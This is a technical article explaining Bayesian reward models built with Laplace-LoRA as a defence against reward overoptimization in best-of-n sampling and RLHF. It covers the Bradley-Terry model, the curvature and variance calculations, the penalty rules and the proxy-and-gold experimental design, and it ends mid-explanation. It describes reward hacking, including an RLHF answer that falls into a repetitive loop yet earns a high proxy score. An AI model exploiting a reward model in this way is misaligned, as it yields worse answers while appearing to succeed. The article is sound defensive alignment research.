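# Bayesian reward models with Laplace-LoRA as a defence against reward overoptimization

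## How choosing the highest-scoring answer exploits a reward model's errors

In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, a workshop paper at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues proposed a defence against a common failure in methods that steer language models towards answers people prefer. These methods rely on a reward model, a network that gives a prompt and response a single score meant to predict human preference. Yang and colleagues estimate how uncertain each score is and subtract a penalty for that uncertainty, so that an answer is less likely to be chosen for a high score that has little support in the training data.

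Developers can use a reward model's scores to pick the highest-scoring of many sampled answers, or to train the language model to write high-scoring answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both methods select for high scores, and a high score can come from a good answer or from a mistake in the reward model.

### Training on pairs, choosing among many

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model by adding an output layer that gives a single number. The training data contain no scores, only comparisons. For a prompt x, an annotator sees two responses and marks one as better; call the preferred response y_w and the other y_l. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects these choices to scores:

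P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the weights to maximize the average log probability of the annotators' recorded choices over the dataset.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change the predicted preferences, even if the constant differs between prompts. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores that the same reward model gives to other responses to the same prompt.

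Best-of-n sampling needs no more than that. The language model generates n responses to a prompt independently, the reward model scores each one, and the procedure returns the response with the highest score. No weights change. But as n grows, the returned responses look less and less like the model's ordinary output, and researchers measure that shift with the KL divergence, a distance between probability distributions expressed in nats. The usual formula for best-of-n is

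KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original model can be calculated from the responses' ranks. Let u be the share of the model's possible responses that score below a given one. For a single random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, it has density n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, log n + (n − 1)·log u, under the best-of-n distribution. Since log u averages −1/n under that distribution, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Yang and colleagues drew 12,500 responses per prompt, so log n is 9.43, the second term is almost exactly 1, and the divergence is about 8.4 nats. It grows slowly with n and is already 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

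Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers. Selection can at most return the better answer every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to contain repeats. This is usually true of long, open-ended answers, but not of answers to a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", for which Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose at n of about 20. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is an upper bound but still use it, so the true divergence may be below 8.4 nats.

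### When a higher score means a worse answer

Reward overoptimization, also called reward hacking, occurs when selecting more strongly for a reward model's score starts to lower the true quality of the answers. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers distinguish the proxy reward model, an imperfect model used to select answers, from the gold reward model, a larger one used in experiments as a stand-in for human judgement.

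Yang and colleagues give an extreme example in which the prompt asks for a company that gives back to the community. The response opens with a sentence about judging companies by their donations, then falls into a loop in which companies should "ensure compliance and ensure quality and quality" until the text breaks off. The proxy reward model scored it 7.1 and the gold reward model scored it −0.9. The two models may not share a scale, so the eight-point gap is hard to interpret. The training record is better evidence, because the proxy score kept rising while the gold score collapsed after a few thousand steps.

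This response came from RLHF, so it is only a limited guide to how best-of-n sampling fails. Best-of-n can raise the probability of any particular response at most n-fold, which follows from the exact distribution that Beirami and colleagues give. Text that the original model would almost never write stays rare even at n = 12,500. RLHF updates the model's weights repeatedly and has no such limit. Best-of-n should therefore fail more mildly, by returning plausible answers whose scores are too high.

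Why too high? Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. The more candidates there are, the greater the chance that the winning one owes its place to an overestimate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions. Then the expected gold score of a response rises with its proxy score, but only by the fraction

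Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error)).

If the two variances are equal, a response that scores four points above the average is on average only two points better.

With errors of this kind, the gold score still rises, only more slowly than predicted, so they cannot explain a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to what they call extremal Goodhart, a term from an existing taxonomy. Selection favours responses outside the range of the training data, where the link between proxy and quality is weaker. In their example, longer answers were better throughout the training data, so a reward model may learn that longer is always better. Selection will then favour answers far longer than any that annotators saw.

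In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) make this distinction more precise mathematically. When true rewards are bounded and errors are independent of them, the effect of drawing more samples depends on how often very large errors occur. With normal errors, more samples keep helping. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat thicker tails, the benefit levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, an extreme score eventually carries no information about quality, and best-of-n does no better on average than picking a response at random. If the spread of the errors instead depends on quality and is widest among the poorest responses, even normal errors can make best-of-n worse than random choice, because those responses then get the very highest scores. This last case is the closest to Yang and colleagues' concern that poor responses in regions with little training data receive high scores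 by accident.

Ordinary tests of a reward model can miss these errors because they average over many responses that selection would rarely return. Gui and colleagues point out that when the highest-scoring of n = 64 responses is selected, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. By the same calculation, about half come from the top 1/18,000 of scores when n = 12,500.

In practice, choosing the highest-scoring answer reduces quality less often than the theory might suggest, at least for modest n. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, using tasks where a program or answer key can check correctness. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than the pool as a whole in only six combinations, all in code generation. In one of these, quality peaked at n = 2 and then fell; in three others, it fell as soon as there was any selection. But the pools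 held 32 responses per prompt, so even where quality rose up to n = 32, it might still fall with thousands of responses.

### Measuring the peak

Tracing such a curve takes many judgements of true quality, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense in 2022 with a design that later work, including that of Yang and colleagues, has largely copied. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, setting aside a tenth of the pairs for testing. They then selected responses with a proxy and scored the selected responses with the gold model. Because reward scores have no fixed zero, they shifted each model's scores so that the original language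 model's responses averaged zero.

The gold score rose and then fell, an inverted U. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the best-of-n curves fitted

gold score = d(α − βd),

where α sets the initial gain and β the damage. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, about 10 nats, where it held. Larger proxies had smaller β. More training comparisons also helped, but they found no clean rule for how much, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. The design also has a built-in blind spot, which they acknowledge: it captures the gap between proxy and gold, but not the gap between the gold model and what people actually want.

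Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, have since supplied a rule for the data. The attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min{log M, K},

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL budget, the divergence that selection may spend. While K is the smaller quantity, harder selection pays. Once K passes log M, the comparisons have no more information to give, and further selection risks overoptimization. The reasoning behind the limit is simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of m draws from a normal distribution lies only about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean.

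The experiment used newer and larger models than Gao's. Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a gold model with 70 billion parameters, labelled the pairs, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. M ranged from 600 to 300,000, and n went up to 8,192. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues recorded the peak gold gain over all n. A linear fit of these peaks against √log M had an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 with noise-free labels and about 0.95 to 0.96 with noisy ones. Growth in proportion to √M fitted much worse, with an R² of 0.72 to 0.80. The evidence for the square root in √log M is weaker, since plain log M fitted almost as well and the two were statistically indistinguishable for the smallest proxy.

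In either version, adding data helps slowly. A 500-fold increase, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √log M by only 40%. This is a good reason to look for a way to identify which scores the existing data don't support.

### Thin data and noisy labels

Only some kinds of uncertainty would help here. If two answers are equally good, annotators will split evenly between them however many the developer hires, and a perfect reward model would give both the same score. Statisticians call this noise in the labels aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little training data, and more data would reduce it. It arises when an answer resembles nothing in the training comparisons, because many different settings of the weights would explain those comparisons about equally well and still give the answer very different scores.

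The two add up. If Y is the label on a pair and θ the weights of the reward model, then

Var(Y) = Var_θ(E[Y | θ]) + E_θ(Var[Y | θ]).

The first term on the right is epistemic and measures how much the predicted preference varies across plausible values of the weights. The second is the label noise that would remain even if the weights were known exactly. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, explains that under Bradley-Terry this noise enters only when a score difference is converted into the probability of a choice. The score itself is a fixed function of prompt and response, so any uncertainty about it is epistemic. Some other reward models drop this assumption and predict both a mean and a variance for each reward, where the variance reflects ambiguity in the human data.

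Label noise is the wrong signal for catching unfamiliar responses. Penalising it would lower the scores of answers people disagree about, including familiar ones that the reward model scores correctly. It also wouldn't reliably catch the looping answer about compliance. A network that predicts label noise learns from the same comparisons as the reward model, so its noise estimates are as unreliable as its scores on responses far from those comparisons. Noise also tends to average out. In the noisy-label runs of Aouad and colleagues, a third of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones, but the peak gain still followed the same trend.

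An ordinary reward model gives an answer a single score with no estimate of epistemic uncertainty, whether the answer is familiar or a string of repeated phrases. Yang and colleagues use Laplace-LoRA, a calculation they run after training, to add a variance to each score.

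## How Laplace-LoRA attaches an uncertainty to each score

*Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) introduced Laplace-LoRA to correct the overconfidence of language models fine-tuned on small datasets, and it was later applied to reward models. The method does not alter the trained model. It estimates how much the trained weights could change while still fitting the training data about equally well, and then how much those changes would affect a given output.

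### From trained weights to a spread of weights

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to fine-tune a language model. Such a model consists largely of weight matrices, each of which turns an input vector a into an output vector h. LoRA freezes the original matrix W₀ and adds a trainable correction, the product of two thin matrices:

h = W₀a + BAa.

If W₀ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it holds 16.8 million weights. At a LoRA rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so the correction has only 65,536 weights. Yang and colleagues used LoRA on LLaMA2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and trained about 6 million weights. Laplace-LoRA treats only the LoRA weights as uncertain, which makes a Bayesian calculation feasible for a model of this size.

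Let θ stand for all the LoRA weights together. The calculation starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive. Here the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance 1/λ in every direction, and λ is its precision. Zero weights mean no correction, so the prior favours small changes to the pretrained model, and a larger λ favours them more strongly. Combining the prior with the training data gives the posterior, whose logarithm is, up to a constant,

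log P(data | θ) − (λ/2)‖θ‖².

For a reward model, the first term is the Bradley-Terry log probability of the annotators' choices. The weights that maximize the whole expression are the maximum a posteriori (MAP) weights, and the score the model gives with those weights is the MAP reward.

Computing the full posterior is out of reach, so the Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian around the peak. At a peak the slope is zero, and close by the log posterior looks like an upside-down parabola. A distribution whose logarithm is a parabola is a Gaussian. It is narrow in directions where the log posterior falls off steeply and wide where it is nearly flat. Its covariance is the inverse of the curvature:

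Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹,

where F is the curvature that comes from the data and λI, a multiple of the identity matrix, is the curvature that comes from the prior. The main text of both papers by Yang and colleagues prints the λ term with the wrong sign, which would make a stronger prior increase the uncertainty. An appendix to the 2023 paper has the correct form.

### What a preference pair rules out

The exact curvature of a neural network's training objective can have the wrong sign in some directions, which would make the formula produce negative variances. Yang and colleagues avoid this by using the Fisher information for F. The Fisher information is the outer product of the gradient of a label's log probability with itself (the matrix of all pairwise products of the gradient's entries), averaged over the labels that the model itself predicts.

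For preference pairs the result is simple. Let d be the gradient of the first response's score minus the gradient of the second's, and let p be the predicted probability that the first is preferred. If the first wins, the gradient of the log probability is (1 − p)d. If the second wins, it is −pd. Averaging the outer products gives

p(1 − p)² ddᵀ + (1 − p)p² ddᵀ = p(1 − p) ddᵀ,

and F is the sum of p(1 − p) ddᵀ over all training pairs.

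So a pair narrows the posterior only along d, the direction that changes the gap between its two scores. F contains no information about a change in the weights that raises both scores equally. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.16 at p = 0.8 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so it makes pairs with p near 0.5 count most. At p = 0.99, a small change in the weights barely alters the probability of the label, so the label provides little information about the weights.

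The last step carries the uncertainty over from the weights to the score. Laplace-LoRA replaces the network by its straight-line approximation around the trained weights,

r_θ(x, y) ≈ r_MAP(x, y) + gᵀ(θ − θ_MAP),

where g is the gradient of this response's score with respect to the LoRA weights. One could instead draw random weights from the Gaussian and run the network with each draw, but earlier research had found that the linearized version usually predicts better. A linear function of a Gaussian is itself Gaussian, so the score has the MAP reward as its mean and the reward variance

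Λ(x, y) = gᵀΣg.

The variance is large when the score depends on directions in which the training pairs left the weights free.

Suppose a reward model has two weights, λ = 1, and 100 training pairs that all have gradient difference d = (1, 0) and p = 0.8. Each pair adds 0.16 to the first diagonal entry of F, so F + λI is diag(17, 1) and Σ is diag(1/17, 1). Response A has gradient (2, 0) and response B has gradient (0, 2), so both had a variance of 4 before training. The 100 comparisons reduce A's variance to 4/17, or about 0.24, but leave B's at 4 because none of them involved the second weight. If p had been 0.99 for every pair, A's variance would have fallen only to about 2.

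Variance also grows with distance along a familiar direction. An answer with gradient (10, 0) has a variance of 5.9, higher than that of response B. This matters for the reward model that has learned to favour length, because a very long answer multiplies any error in the weight on length. But under every weight setting in this example, the score still rises in a straight line with length. Λ represents uncertainty about the weights, assuming the model's form is correct, so it doesn't account for the possibility that quality stops rising at some length.

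Λ also includes uncertainty that doesn't help in choosing between answers. Suppose the model had a third weight that shifted every score by the same amount, so that each response's gradient gained an entry of 1. Comparisons would provide no information about this weight, and both variances would rise by 1, to 1.24 and 5. The shift cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the variance of the difference is 4.24, whereas adding the two variances would give 6.24. A full treatment would therefore include the covariances between the errors in different responses' scores. In their classification experiments, Yang and colleagues kept the covariances between the possible answers, and methods that ignored them sometimes did worse. The penalties in the reward-model paper use only each response's own variance.

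### Storing the curvature and choosing λ

With 6 million LoRA weights, F would have 36 trillion entries and fill about 144 terabytes at four bytes each. Yang and colleagues shrink it with Kronecker-factored curvature, an established approximation that ignores interactions between layers. For each layer, it builds one matrix from the layer's inputs and another from the gradients at its outputs. The Kronecker product of the two, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, approximates the layer's full block of F.

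LoRA makes this awkward. Yang and colleagues treat A and B as two separate layers, and for each of them one factor is tiny (8 by 8) while the other is 4,096 by 4,096, as large as the frozen matrix itself. Storing it would cancel the memory that LoRA saves. They therefore keep only its strongest directions, ten in the configuration they describe, and update these as each new input or gradient arrives, without ever building the large matrix. Standard matrix identities then give the variance in the form

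Λ = ‖g‖²/λ − (reduction due to the data).

This is 4 − 3.76 = 0.24 for response A and 4 − 0 = 4 for response B. Dropping the weaker directions can only make the reduction smaller, so any error from this shortcut overstates the uncertainty.

The variances also depend heavily on λ. With λ = 0.1, response A has a variance of 0.25 and response B has a variance of 40. With λ = 10, the variances are 0.15 and 0.4. The prior alone sets the variance of B, the unfamiliar response, whose score a penalty is supposed to lower.

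Yang and colleagues choose λ by maximizing the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior distribution of the weights. A very wide prior puts most of its probability on weights that explain the labels badly, and a very narrow one gives almost no probability to the trained weights, so the best λ lies in between. Finding it requires no validation set, which helps when data are scarce. But the prior variance of a weight that affects no training example doesn't change this average. The method therefore fits λ only to the directions in weight space that the data inform, then applies it to the others too. The variance of response B depends on the assumption that λ suits those other directions.

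The centre of the Gaussian is also an approximation, though a smaller one. The term (λ/2)‖θ‖² corresponds to weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, but Yang and colleagues trained their reward model with weight decay set to zero. Its "MAP" weights are therefore in effect a maximum-likelihood fit, and the prior affects only the width of the Gaussian. This makes little difference where data are plentiful. If the labels in the example split 80 to 20, the maximum-likelihood value of the first weight is 1.39, and a prior with λ = 1 would move the peak to about 1.31. In directions without data, a true MAP fit would pull the weights to zero, while training without the penalty leaves them roughly where they started.

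### The first tests, on multiple-choice questions

The 2023 experiments measured calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions. A model that is 90% confident and right 70% of the time has an error of 20 points. A model with a low error can still be inaccurate, since one that guesses at random and reports chance-level confidence has an error of zero.

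Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on six question-answering tasks. The most striking result came from the small version of Winogrande, a common-sense test with two options per question and only 640 training examples. Standard fine-tuning had a calibration error of 31.2 points, which, at 67% accuracy, implies an average confidence of nearly 99%. An ensemble of three separately fine-tuned models reduced the error to 24.7. Laplace-LoRA reduced it to 22.8 when applied to the last layer alone and to 2.1 when applied to all LoRA weights, with accuracy unchanged. The last-layer version does much worse because, when the marginal likelihood sets λ, almost all of the uncertainty in the outputs comes from the lower layers. This is a reason to be cautious about reward models that save computation by putting a Bayesian treatment only on the final layer.

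Laplace-LoRA reduced the error less when the error was smaller to begin with. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with 9,400 training examples, it cut the error from 4.0 to 2.1. Averaging three checkpoints from a single training run gave a lower error than Laplace-LoRA, at 1.2.

For reward models, behaviour on unfamiliar inputs matters more. Yang and colleagues tested the model they had fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, on other subjects. Laplace-LoRA cut the error on OpenBookQA by 60%, from 16.1 to 6.4. It cut the error by only 30% on law questions, from 35.2 to 24.7, and by 34% on engineering questions, from 38.4 to 25.5. No other method in the comparison did as well, but the model was still badly overconfident on the subjects furthest from its training data.

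A diagonal approximation of the curvature, which ignores all interactions between weights, did not reliably improve calibration. With λ set by the marginal likelihood, it left calibration worse than standard fine-tuning on three of the six tasks, including BoolQ, where the calibration error rose from 4.0 to 17.0. It did much better with λ tuned on a validation set, so the problem was largely that the approximation was too crude for choosing λ.

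Temperature scaling came much closer to Laplace-LoRA than the ensemble did. It divides all of a model's outputs by a single number, chosen on a validation set, before converting them into probabilities. When both methods could use a validation set, Laplace-LoRA had the lower calibration error on five of the six tasks, often by a point or two, and the higher error on the sixth (7.5 against 4.6). But dividing every reward by the same number doesn't change the ranking of responses, so temperature scaling can't prevent overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. Because it still nearly matched Laplace-LoRA on calibration, good calibration is weak evidence that a method assigns the most uncertainty to the right responses. The tests also used classification tasks with known answers, whereas a reward score has no correct value to check against. None of them examined whether Λ is larger for responses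 whose scores are wrong.

Adding the Laplace step raised memory use in training by 1 to 5% and running time by 2 to 14%. The timings included ten passes to collect the curvature, though one would be enough.

### Comparisons from 2026

Newer methods learn a distribution over the LoRA weights during training instead of fitting one afterwards. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method with Laplace-LoRA on the same six tasks and LLaMA2-7B model. Laplace-LoRA had the lower calibration error on four of the tasks. But the Laplace-LoRA figures are identical to those from 2023, so they were probably copied and should not count as a replication.

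The results on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, do add new evidence. For Qwen2.5-14B, calibration error was 12.2 with standard fine-tuning, 10.7 with temperature scaling, 7.1 with Laplace-LoRA and 5.8 with Bayesian-LoRA. For a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 9.0, 8.9, 7.1 and 6.3. Laplace-LoRA therefore still reduced calibration error more than temperature scaling did on models two to four times the size of the original, though the newer Bayesian-LoRA reduced it further on both.

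Lin and colleagues also measured how long predictions take, which the 2023 timings did not include. Laplace-LoRA took 4.4 times as long as the plain model, compared with about 3 times for a three-model ensemble. Each Laplace-LoRA prediction needs gradients as well as an ordinary pass through the network, and best-of-n sampling repeats this extra computation for every candidate it scores.

A broader benchmark was much less favourable. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, ran Laplace-LoRA and eight other methods on Qwen3 models of several sizes. On small Winogrande, Laplace-LoRA improved the 8-billion-parameter model's calibration error only from 22.7 to 18.9, while temperature scaling reached 12.6. On a version with 10,000 training examples it tied for the best result, at 2.3. On ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions, the outcome depended on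 the size of the model:

| Model size (parameters) | Standard fine-tuning | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 36.3 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 20.0 | 6.4 | 18.3 |
| 4 billion | 10.0 | 2.6 | 31.9 |
| 8 billion | 7.9 | 2.8 | 42.9 |
| 14 billion | 5.7 | 1.9 | 45.7 |

The large errors at the bottom are due to underconfidence. With Laplace-LoRA, the 14-billion-parameter model answered 90% of the questions correctly, so its error could reach 45.7 points only if its confidence was far too low, probably about 45% on average. The smallest model was right 58% of the time and its confidence was close to that, so the 14-billion-parameter model was probably less confident despite being much more accurate.

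One possible cause is the factor p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of an answer. If this holds for every training answer, the data supply almost no curvature and the prior almost alone sets the width. Samplawski and colleagues suspect a related problem in their test of active learning, where a model repeatedly picks the examples it should learn from next. Laplace-LoRA was the only Bayesian method that did not improve on the ordinary baselines, which they attribute to poor curvature estimates from very small training sets. They also found that its memory use during prediction grew steeply with model size, and judged its performance inconsistent across datasets.

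One of their tests is more relevant to reward models. They added heavy noise to medical images and looked at the questions a vision-language model then got wrong. The model stayed confident in these wrong answers after standard fine-tuning, but was much less confident with Laplace-LoRA and the other Bayesian methods. Temperature scaling was again competitive, so part of the effect may be lower confidence on all answers.

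The reward model of Yang and colleagues has 70 million parameters, fewer than any model in the benchmark. If the pattern on ARC-Challenge carries over to preference data, they tested Laplace-LoRA at the model size where it works best, and reward models with billions of parameters would be a harder case.

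## How the uncertainty penalty changes the choice, and what the experiment found

Once every response has a variance as well as a score, best-of-n sampling can rank the candidates on both. Yang and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. The standard-deviation rule ranks responses by

r_MAP(x, y) − k√Λ(x, y),

and the variance rule ranks them by

r_MAP(x, y) − kΛ(x, y).

The penalty weight k sets how much uncertainty lowers a score, and k = 0 gives ordinary best-of-n sampling. (The second version of the paper swaps the subscripts on the two rules, so its formulas are a safer guide than its labels.)

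### Where the choice flips

In the two-weight example, responses A and B have variances of 0.24 and 4, so their standard deviations are 0.49 and 2. If A has a MAP reward of 1.0 and B has 1.6, ordinary best-of-n picks B. The standard-deviation rule picks A when 1.0 − 0.49k exceeds 1.6 − 2k, which requires k above about 0.40. The variance rule picks A when 1.0 − 0.24k exceeds 1.6 − 4k, which requires k above about 0.16.

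These two values of k are not comparable. If every reward were ten times larger, the standard deviations would grow tenfold and the variances a hundredfold. The choice would still flip at k = 0.40 under the standard-deviation rule, but at k = 0.016 under the variance rule. A value of k that works for one reward model under the variance rule may therefore be far too large or too small for another.

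Even on a fixed scale, either rule can be the harsher one for the same k. The gap between two variances equals the gap between the standard deviations times their sum. For A and B the sum is 2.49, so the variance rule separates them 2.49 times as strongly as the standard deviation rule. For two responses with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3, the sum is 0.4, so the variance rule separates them only 0.4 times as strongly. The variance rule gives little weight to small differences in uncertainty among fairly certain responses and penalizes very uncertain ones heavily.

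Under the reward model's Gaussian, B's lead over A has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 4.24, so B has a 61% chance of being the better answer. Either penalty, if strong enough to flip the choice, therefore selects the answer that is less likely to be better.

### Why should uncertainty lower a score at all?

Because the Gaussian's mean is the MAP reward, a developer who simply wanted the highest expected reward would ignore the variance.

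If the Bayesian model is exactly right, the posterior mean needs no further correction for the winner's curse. It already takes the prior and all the training data into account, so it is the correct expectation even for the top scorer among 12,500. The curse applies to raw estimates that no prior has pulled towards the average. Yang and colleagues trained their reward model without weight decay, so its scores are closer to raw estimates, and a penalty can supply some of the missing correction. The penalty is a rough substitute because it only lowers uncertain scores, while a proper correction would also raise those that are too low. In best-of-n sampling, however, the top scores usually do need lowering.

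Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give a different justification. They consider reinforcement learning with a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original model, and ask which single number should replace the reward when the reward is uncertain. They imagine an adversary who can replace the believed distribution of the reward, p, with a worse one, Q. The adversary pays for the change, so the effective reward is the lowest attainable value of

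E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q ‖ p).

For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², lowering the mean by δ costs the adversary βδ²/(2σ²). The best choice is δ = σ²/β. Half of that reduction goes on the cost, which leaves

μ − σ²/(2β).

This is the variance rule with k = 1/(2β). In the example, the choice flips from B to A when β falls below about 3.1. The standard-deviation rule follows if the adversary instead faces no KL penalty but must keep the KL divergence within a fixed limit ρ. The largest possible reduction is then σ√(2ρ), so k = √(2ρ).

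Hahami and colleagues also derive the opposite result, in which uncertainty raises the effective reward. They treat exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal and average it over the uncertain reward. Because the exponential curves upwards, an unexpectedly high reward raises the average more than an equally likely low one reduces it. The effective reward becomes μ + σ²/(2β). With β = 1, B's score would rise from 1.6 to 3.6. They acknowledge that treating exp(r/β) as a probability is informal for Gaussian rewards, which have no upper limit.

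A Bayesian reward model doesn't determine whether uncertainty should lower a score, raise it or leave it alone. The penalty is chosen to guard against overestimates. The adversary argument supports that choice and the form of the variance rule, but not any particular k, since best-of-n sampling has no β. Even in reinforcement learning, Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the KL penalty and the adversary only for simplicity. They also say that the variance is useful only if it tracks real epistemic uncertainty, and suspect that hand-tuned penalty weights in earlier work partly compensated for variances that did not track it.

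A developer may also care more about avoiding harm than about the average result. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, define risk as the chance that optimizing a noisy reward leaves the model with a lower true reward than it started with. They illustrate this with three possible responses, the worst of which has a very uncertain reward estimate. Over 1,000 simulated sets of estimates, the model got worse 39% of the time when the variances were ignored and 0.15% of the time when they were used. The example favours caution because the worst response has the least reliable estimate and the simulation supplies the true variances.

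### Uncertainty that responses share

What matters for the choice is the variance of the difference between two scores:

Var(r_A − r_B) = Λ_A + Λ_B − 2·Cov(r_A, r_B).

Neither penalty rule uses the covariance. The extra weight described earlier, which shifts every score equally, raises the variances of A and B to 1.24 and 5. Under the variance rule, this lowers both scores by k, so the choice still flips at k = 0.16. Under the standard-deviation rule, the choice flips at k = 0.53 instead of 0.40, because adding 1 to a small variance raises its square root more than adding 1 to a large one. If the shared variance were 100 instead of 1, the choice would flip at k = 3.2. Shared uncertainty therefore shrinks the difference between the standard-deviation penalties for familiar and unfamiliar responses.

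Real reward models do seem to share much of their uncertainty across responses. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and scored the answers in RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. They measured how much the ten models disagreed about the preferred answer's score, and about its lead over the rejected answer:

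| Part of RewardBench | Mean variance of the preferred answer's score | Mean variance of its lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Chat-hard | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If the errors in the two scores were independent and equally large, the variance of the lead would be about twice that of a single score. On reasoning, it is only about 2% of a single score's variance, because the models disagree mostly about the general level of the scores, which doesn't affect the choice. These variances come from separately trained models, so they don't show how large the shared part of Λ is. But Laplace-LoRA has no data to reduce that part with.

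The variance rule handles a uniform shift correctly but can still mishandle other kinds of covariance. Suppose two responses have gradients (0, 2) and (0, −2). Each has a variance of 4, so both rules penalize them equally and choose the one with the higher MAP reward. But any error in the second weight moves their scores in opposite directions, so the variance of the difference is 16, whereas it would be zero if both responses had gradient (0, 2).

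Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that separate penalties are too pessimistic because they can assume worst cases that can't all be true at once. The response with gradient (0, 2) scores worst if the second weight is low, while the one with gradient (0, −2) scores worst if it is high. Their method, AdvPO, looks for a single setting of the reward model's final-layer weights that is worst for the language model's responses as a whole. It also measures those responses against reference answers, such as ones that annotators preferred, so uncertainty common to both cancels.

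One experiment compared AdvPO with reinforcement learning that used the same uncertainty estimates but penalized each response separately. GPT-4 and human annotators judged the answers. AdvPO won 36% of comparisons and lost 24.5% on a dialogue dataset, and won 67% and lost 30% on summaries. It also beat a version of itself without reference answers by 74% to 17% on summaries, so much of its advantage on that task may come from good reference answers, which best-of-n sampling doesn't normally have.

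The distance between scores matters too. If B's MAP reward were 10, a standard deviation of 2 would leave little doubt that B beat A. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) proposes penalizing a response according to how much its reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses. In a reinforcement learning test, this penalty gave a higher win rate than penalizing the standard deviation, and training kept improving the model for longer. The paper's reward model learns its variances from the preference data, which means they may partly reflect disagreement among annotators, so the result may not carry over to Laplace-LoRA.

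### The experiment

Yang and colleagues tested the two simple rules with the proxy-and-gold design, in a set-up from an earlier paper on reward ensembles. They fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of small open language models, to follow instructions from AlpacaFarm, a collection of prompts, answers and human preferences. This model wrote the answers. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on AlpacaFarm's human preferences.

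The Pythia language model wrote two answers to each training prompt, and the gold model labelled them. Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned a proxy reward model on these pairs, using LoRA at rank 8, and added the Laplace step. The proxy was a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, a hundredth as many as the gold model. For the test, the language model wrote 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 new prompts.

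Plotting gold reward against n would normally require many fresh sets of n answers at every value of n. Yang and colleagues instead used an established estimator that reuses the same answers. For each prompt, it averages the result of best-of-n over every possible subset of n answers from the N available. With the answers ranked from lowest to highest proxy score, the answer at position i wins in a share

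C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

of the subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. To win, an answer must be in the subset and the other n − 1 must all rank below it.

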